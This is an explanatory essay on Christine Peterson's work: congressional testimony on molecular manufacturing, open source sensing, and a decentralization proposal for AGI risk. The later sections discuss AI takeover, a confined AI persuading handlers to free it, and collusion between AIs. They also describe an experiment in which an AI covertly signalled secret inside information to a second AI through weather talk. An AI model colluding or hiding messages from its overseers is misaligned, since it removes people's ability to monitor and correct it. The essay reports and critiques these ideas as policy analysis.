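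Colvin told the committee that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines. Speaking as a chemist, she thought many of the proposed ways of building them were untenable, and she wanted to spend the money on studying the health and environmental effects of existing nanomaterials. Peterson agreed that research on those effects needed more funding. But she said that in more than 20 years of looking she had found no substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing, and joked that if she ever did, she could do something else.

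Colvin and Peterson were partly discussing different things, since Colvin objected to machines that copy themselves, while Peterson had mainly described tiny factories with conveyor belts and robotic arms. But Peterson also defended replication when Representative David Wu asked why anyone should expect to build a small self-replicating machine when nobody had built a large one. She answered that large parts always have flaws, whereas molecules can be atomically perfect, and that engineers could design for predictability, which evolution had not done with proteins. Her answer explains why the parts might be uniform, but not how a machine would assemble them.

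Congress did not order the review she wanted. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law that December, required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure through their own attractions, whereas in molecular manufacturing, machines would put them in place. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) objected that the act had left out molecular manufacturing, the subject that most needed study.

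In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council committee chose to consider systems that could build complex, multi-part products with molecular precision. It concluded that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems but could not yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. It favoured funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. The report did not give Peterson the answer she had wanted, one that would let policymakers act.

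Winner instead proposed that small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, should read the documents, question the experts and write reports advising the government. They might begin by asking whether military uses of nanotechnology would make people safer, or whether industrial uses would create or destroy jobs. He pointed to nuclear power, where planners had avoided public discussion of costs, safety and waste, and public support collapsed when those problems came out.

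Physicists have no special authority on whether the public should pay for a molecular factory, though they can say whether one is possible. Peterson accepted the need for wide public discussion, but she told the committee that the technology was "inexorable", and Winner objected to this kind of claim. In the version of his testimony published by Talbott and Winner (2003), he said that calling a development inevitable implies that people who have only just heard of it have no legitimate part in the decision. Even if Peterson was right that somebody would build molecular factories, Americans could still choose whether to fund the fast project she had in mind.

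Winner had more success with the legislators. To his surprise, the House included his panels in the bill it passed in May 2003, and the final act listed them as one possible way to hold public discussions.

### From surveillance to open sensors

At a convention of open source programmers in July 2008, Peterson returned to nanoscale surveillance, one of the abuses she had described to Congress a few years earlier. She warned that cheap, networked sensors were coming and that officials in Washington tended to respond to terrorism with surveillance. Route Fifty's *Privacy and sensor networks* (2008) reported that she wanted programmers involved because they understood how security, privacy and freedom affect one another.

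Future Salon's *Open Source Sensing* (2008), the abstract of a talk that October, describes her alternative. Citizens would control sensors that detected only specific weapons, and communities would share just enough data to reassure their neighbours, including other countries. She hoped this could prevent wars like the one in Iraq. Foresight turned the idea into the Open Source Sensing Initiative, which had a website by February 2009. That month, Foresight Institute's *Civil nanotechnology* reprinted a short article in which Peterson extended the plan to pollution. Brad Templeton, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the initiative. He saw no easy solution but thought open source methods might help, according to CIOL's *Open source sensing initiative launched*.

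In a 2010 talk, transcribed on diyhpl.us, Peterson proposed deciding how open a system should be by asking what needs to be open, what can be open and what must not be. In electronic voting, for example, the public needs to be able to inspect the machines' hardware and software, but nobody should be able to find out that John Smith voted Democratic. She insisted only that the software's makers disclose the source code, not that the software be open source.

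### Testing a sensor in a sewer

In the same talk, Peterson said that researchers had begun tracking prescription drugs that pass through people into the sewers, and that others then wanted to track illegal drugs too. She advised leaving illegal drugs out, because people will not accept security sensors that might also catch them for something else. Suppose a city wants to install a cheap sewer sensor that detects only an industrial solvent and the poison ricin.

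The list of target substances, the hardware design and the software need to be open, since residents have no other way to tell that the sensor ignores drugs. The city also needs to publish its rules on who receives the readings and how long they keep them. Peterson expected these sensors to be programmable, so someone independent also has to check that the device in the sewer still matches the published design, especially after an update.

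The solvent readings for a whole district can be open because they show residents the pollution there without revealing much about any one person. The city can also let others copy and improve the sensor, which might make it cheaper and better, but residents do not need this to trust the sensor.

Readings that expose an individual must not be open. A sensor under a single building that could detect medicines might reveal that a resident had a particular illness. It is safer for a city to use a sensor that cannot detect medicines than to collect such data and guard it, because there is then no data to leak.

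Ricin is a harder case because a positive reading under one building would cast suspicion on a few households. The city should not publish the reading at once, but somebody has to investigate it. Voting does not raise this problem, since no official ever needs to know how John Smith voted. The test separates public information from private information, but the city also needs to decide which officials may see the private readings, and on whose authority. Peterson mentioned that people might negotiate over who gets the data, but did not pursue the idea.

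She also defended a "freedom to sense" against a proposal in New York City to require licences for sensors. This freedom conflicts with her wish for sensors with strict limits. If anyone may sense anything, a landlord is free to test a tenant's waste for drugs. Preventing that would require a law limiting what private people may detect, or at least what they may do with the results.

### Can open defences keep up with attackers?

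Peterson claimed that in the long run open source defences would "likely be the only ones capable of keeping up" with offensive technology. As evidence, she said that open source software already dealt with computer viruses faster. The reasoning is that many people examining a defence can find and repair its weaknesses sooner than a small closed team would.

The Slashdot user destinyland reported the claim in 2009 in *Sensing Technology As Open Source's New Frontier*. One reader objected that sensors, unlike programs, have to be manufactured, paid for and shipped. Others replied that only the design needs to be open and that interpreting the readings is largely a software problem. These replies support open development, but they do not address the point about speed. Programmers can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas a city may need months to replace the sensors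 in its sewers.

Participants in the same discussion raised the objection that attackers can read the source too, and gave the usual answer that defenders can as well. This answer is weaker for sensors than for software. To protect privacy, Peterson wanted the public to be able to verify what each sensor cannot detect, but a poisoner could use the same information to choose a substance the sensors would miss. The city could add secret sensors for other weapons, but then residents would have to trust the authorities again.

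Even so, the objection is far more serious for open-source nanotechnology than for open sensors, because publishing the design of a molecular factory might give attackers the means to make weapons, while publishing the design of a ricin detector does not teach anyone to make ricin. The futurist Jamais Cascio described two possible outcomes of openness in a scenario called "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse", which Peterson quoted in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology*. Widely shared knowledge might help more people respond to threats, or it might let angry individuals cause destruction without warning. Cascio leaned towards the hopeful version, but said that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet. Peterson commented that the decentralised options were worth examining to "see if they can be made to work", which is more cautious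 than her claim about defences.

Bruns had also been more careful, suggesting a mix of open and closed systems. He thought that sharing information usually helped defenders against computer viruses, but that it was far too early to know whether it would also help defenders against nanoweapons. The comparison depends on people surviving the first attack and repairing the damage, and nobody can wipe a poisoned city and start again as they would with an infected computer.

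The initiative did not last long enough to test any of this. Foresight Institute's *Smartphone projects foster discussion of ubiquitous surveillance*, apparently from 2011, still described it as a current project that aimed to develop standards for sensors and their data. It seems to have lapsed soon afterwards, and it is unclear whether it ever produced a standard or a device. Others have since built open sensors for environmental research. At Oregon State University, a laboratory founded in 2016 has engineering students help scientists develop such instruments. But Udell (2024), in *Openly Published Environmental Sensing (OPEnS)*, reported that few researchers had adopted the technology, because it requires time to learn, a team with mixed skills, and access to the right equipment.

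## Decentralization as a way to reduce risk from AI

Peterson's plans for nanotechnology and sensors depended on many parties being able to check one another's work. In 2017 she, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann applied the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks. They wanted to avoid putting a single government, company or machine in charge, so they proposed decentralization, which means spreading power over so many parties that none can dominate the rest. They described this proposal in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk.

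### How much of the idea was Peterson's?

Much of this thinking came from Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* he proposed an "active shield", a defence system that would automatically detect and stop attacks made with nanotechnology. He also argued that, because institutions already control other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems". Two years later, he and Miller suggested a way to measure the intelligence of a whole society. They imagined putting something in a box, passing problems in through a window and offering rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish could solve very few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, while a person could solve more and an industrial civilization vastly more.

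The 2017 paper does not specify who wrote which part, but its references give some clues. The material on computer security draws on Miller's research, and Duettmann had written a master's thesis on ethical standards for AI. Peterson seems to have gathered some of the historical examples of constitutions, since the paper credits them to a private message from James Bennett to her. The passages on arms control and open design resemble her 2003 testimony to Congress. She told Wiblin that Miller was the most technical of the three, and Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, traced the key ideas of their later book to Miller and Drexler. Peterson deserves credit for helping to assemble and promote the argument rather than for inventing it.

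### The argument

The case for decentralization has five premises:

1. Civilization is already a superintelligence. People, institutions and machines together solve far more problems than any individual can, and they do so without a single shared goal.
2. Voluntary exchange tends to serve those who take part. People usually agree to a trade only if they expect to gain, so civilization drifts, imperfectly, toward changes that help some people and harm nobody.
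3. To give one dominant AI the right goal, its designers would have to settle what people want or ought to want. Philosophers have disagreed about this for thousands of years and may not finish before AGI arrives.
4. Anyone able to constrain the first AGI could instead use that ability to deploy many AGIs, with different owners and purposes, that check one another.
5. These checks require secure computers, because an AGI that can break into other systems can ignore any rules they enforce.

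Peterson and her co-authors conclude that people should extend civilization's existing checks and balances to AI instead of trying to design a benevolent ruler. Their model is the United States Constitution, which set institutions with conflicting interests against one another. They think AI safety should concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes, just as the Constitution's framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny. They accept that such a system would be slower and less efficient.

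The claim about voluntary exchange is easy to accept for people who have something to trade. The claim that civilization has already survived a test against superintelligences, meaning large companies and governments, is less convincing. These organisations consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders, leak secrets or resign. An organisation made up entirely of AIs might have none of these limits.

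Decentralization also avoids only part of the problem of giving AI the right values. If nobody builds an AI to rule everyone, nobody has to decide what is good for everyone. But each owner still needs an AI that does what the owner asks, and developers may not know how to build one. If they train many AIs by similar methods, the AIs may share faults and be poor checks on one another.

The paper's forecast creates another difficulty. The paper agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sudden takeoff, in which one AI pulls far ahead and seizes control before anyone can respond, is both more likely and more dangerous than a slow one, in which many AIs improve gradually and civilization can absorb them. Yet its picture of civilization absorbing AI fits a slow takeoff much better.

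For a sudden takeoff, they rely on the claim that whoever could constrain the first AGI could deploy many AGIs instead. This does not follow, because a laboratory with a lead of a few weeks might have time to give one AI a goal but not to distribute AIs among parties with different interests and set up rules between them. The laboratory would also have strong commercial and military reasons to keep its lead. If nobody can constrain the first AGI, neither plan works.

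### Can computers be secure enough?

On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a program that only needs to sort a list could delete all that person's files. Duettmann's *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, a chapter of the revised book, compares this to giving a courier your house keys so they can collect one parcel.

In capability-based security, each part of a program starts with no access to anything, and other parts give it "capabilities" as it needs them. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource, such as one file, and grants permission to use it. A program that sorts a list receives a capability for that list and nothing else, so a flaw in the program might ruin the list but cannot affect other files. Engineers call this the principle of least authority.

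The idea dates from the 1960s, but the survey *SoK: Capability Operating Systems* (2026) found that researchers still do not agree on what capabilities are for. The survey's best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that uses capabilities. Its developers completed a mathematical proof of its correctness in 2009, according to a lecture by Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026). Duettmann adds that a team of expert attackers made no progress toward finding an exploitable flaw.

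Peterson and her co-authors argue that a proof of this kind holds however intelligent the attacker is. This is true of what the proof covers, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, and a manufacturer may have built in a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover people. Bostrom had suggested that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and her co-authors find such gullibility implausible, but they offer no evidence and suggest testing it experimentally. An AI could also misuse the capabilities that people deliberately give it. They therefore want to combine least authority with other safeguards, such as inspecting an AI's internals, rewarding cooperation and monitoring results.

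They thought the main obstacle was getting people to adopt secure systems. The world has invested trillions of dollars in insecure software, and they wrote that a security mechanism that adds even 3 percent to costs is unlikely to spread. Trustworthy hardware would run at least ten times slower. They hoped secure systems could develop alongside the old ones and gradually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes.

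Peterson described a harsher remedy to Wiblin, which she attributed to someone she would not name. The US National Security Agency (NSA) would announce that in ten years it would publish every software flaw it had been keeping secret, so everyone would have to switch to secure systems by then. The threat might get people to switch, but carrying it out would expose every hospital and power company that missed the deadline to attack.

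She also predicted in that interview that software would search for security flaws automatically, perhaps within two or three years, and said that patching could not solve the problem. A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, supports her prediction. Duettmann reports that one winning system found and exploited unknown flaws on its own, and concludes that a shortage of human experts no longer limits a coordinated attack.

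Peterson compared patching insecure software to mending a rusting pail, in which new holes open as people fix the old ones. But the collapse of essential services that she feared has not happened. Duettmann says this is because the states with the most powerful attacks do not want to destroy civilization, and in peacetime they mostly use the flaws they know about to spy. They might not be as restrained in a war.

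AI can help defenders too. Wiblin suggested that developers could use the same flaw-finding tools as attackers to test their own software, and Peterson agreed, as long as the developers' tools kept pace. AI may also make proofs like seL4's easier to produce. The abstract of a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) describes AI as "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry" for the mathematical methods involved. A separate program can check such proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

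Easier proofs would make secure software more practical than it looked in 2017, but they are not the redesign Peterson and her co-authors wanted. Developers can prove that a program has no memory errors and still run it with permission to delete every file. Adoption of seL4 is growing slowly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has spent several years building products and systems on it, according to the abstract of a talk by AdamW1 (2026).

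### Watching for weapons

Secure computers would not stop someone from making a biological or nanotechnological weapon in a small laboratory. The paper acknowledges that preventing this would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. It distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. In top-down surveillance, the authorities watch everyone, which tends to produce abuse. In mutual surveillance, which the writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society*, citizens also watch the authorities, which restrains abuse but destroys privacy. In automated monitoring, a network of devices hides its data from people unless it detects something that meets criteria agreed in advance.

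The paper favors automated monitoring, which resembles Peterson's earlier plan for sensors that detect only specific weapons. Its example is ThinThread, a system that William Binney started at the NSA. ThinThread kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 11 attacks and eventually adopted a similar system without the privacy protections. The episode suggests that such protections are fragile when a single agency can remove them. The paper proposes that many parties run the monitors and watch one another, using open source designs that anyone could inspect.

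These monitors would form part of an active shield, which would use physical force against attackers and against any watchers that malfunctioned. The authors say it would hold "an effective monopoly of force". Such a monopoly is hard to reconcile with decentralization. Many parties might own pieces of the shield, but one set of rules would apply everywhere and nobody could opt out, even if an open design let people read the rules. Somebody would have to write those rules, decide what counts as an attack and correct any mistakes.

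Setting up the shield might also start a war. The proposal is for all countries to switch it on together, but the designs would exist before anyone could build them. Whichever side became able to build first could attack the others, and fear of this would give every side a reason to strike early. The proposal acknowledges the difficulty: "We see no simple answer to this challenge." Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of a later book by the same authors, extends the problem to AI. If a country believes that a rival is about to gain an all-powerful AI, it has a reason to attack even if such an AI is impossible. The chapter's remedy is to keep a takeover by one party from looking plausible, but this restates the goal more than it explains how to reach it.

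Bostrom raised a broader objection to relying on a balance of power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials, he argued, someone among billions of people would have used them, however evenly power was spread. He concluded that if a future technology makes mass destruction that easy, civilization can survive only with extremely effective policing and global governance.

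Supporters of decentralization can reply that a world authority with such powers might become a tyranny, a danger Bostrom also recognised, and that automated monitoring could do the policing instead. This is a fair reply, but both sides would still monitor the whole world and back the monitoring with force. They differ mainly over who would control the monitoring. A decentralised system would also need every region to take part, because an attacker could work unobserved in any region that did not.

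### Would AIs still need people?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann developed their argument in the Foresight Institute's 2022 book *Gaming the Future*. Duettmann began publishing a simplified version in October 2024. She presented it as background to Foresight's AI grants and to "d/acc", a movement that favours defensive and decentralised technology.

The book adds a new argument for open source, which Duettmann (2025) repeats in *2. Skim the Manual*. A company can cancel a closed project at any time, so talented programmers may hesitate to put their best work into it. If the project is open source, they can leave and continue it elsewhere, which makes the company's promise that the work will survive believable. This benefit depends on the right to reuse the code, not just to see it.

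The authors hope that AIs could make believable promises in a similar way. Suppose Alice and Bob each instruct an AI agent to hand over their half of a project once the other half arrives. If both agents are open source, each side can check in advance what the other's agent will do. Agents might even prove facts about each other's code and cooperate where people would find it too risky.

In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), his response to the book, Peter McCluskey warned that AIs may be much better than politicians at colluding. The US Constitution, he pointed out, works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs could keep one another in check and still act toward people as an unchecked government. He compared people's position to that of cats, which get food and medical care from humans but have no say when humans cooperate to spay them.

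McCluskey also complained that the book gave little advice on preventing collusion. He turned to Drexler's suggestions, which include having varied AIs criticise one another's answers and giving each AI only the information its task requires. He gave these measures a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

The online chapter now discusses collusion between AIs and describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep this secret, but said it could talk about the weather. When they asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the warning. Publishing the AIs' source code may not prevent collusion, because AIs might understand one another's code far better than people do.

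A slower danger requires no collusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions may have less reason to respond to human needs, even if no AI seizes power. This directly challenges the premise that voluntary exchange benefits its participants, because every step toward that outcome could be voluntary.

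The 2017 paper anticipated part of the problem. It predicted that AGI would make human skills almost worthless, so people would need capital to have anything to trade. It proposed Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trusts would hold most of each share and release it gradually, to protect people from early mistakes. But this wealth would be useful only while somebody enforced people's ownership of it. If AIs ran the courts and the police, people might have no way to make them enforce it.

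The book is more hopeful about work. It suggests that people could still trade with AIs that do everything better, by specialising in the work where their disadvantage is smallest, which economists call comparative advantage. This argument shows that some trade could benefit both sides, but not that people would earn enough to live on. It also fits poorly with the 2017 paper, which predicted that humans would have "little comparative advantage".

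### What Foresight funds

Foresight's AI grants follow the paper's priorities closely. In January, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $4.5–5.5 million a year for four areas: computer security, safe interaction among many AIs, neurotechnology, and automated research and forecasting. It gave least authority and systems inspired by seL4 as examples of security work, and excluded general research on AI alignment. By May, Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) also mentioned decentralised computing and ways to detect collusion between AIs. Foresight's past grantees include Miller, the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

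Foresight later opened "nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers offices and computing power. It wanted AI to speed up science "without locking in centralized power structures", according to Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. The next call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026 and offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. The call covered computing hardware that individuals or communities own, better coordination and accountability, and AI-led work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Computer security, which the 2017 paper had treated as a prerequisite for everything else, no longer had its own category.

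Foresight's rules on openness became stricter over the same period. Neither of the 2025 documents made open source a general condition of funding, though by that December Foresight preferred open source projects unless there were specific reasons against it (Opportunity Desk, 2025). In its 2026 call, Foresight required grantees to open-source their code, data and outputs, and listed no exceptions. Publishing everything helps keep a few companies from controlling the results, but in the same call Foresight warned of "civilization-destroying capabilities" and invited projects in frontier biology. The earlier rule was safer because grantees could withhold dangerous results.
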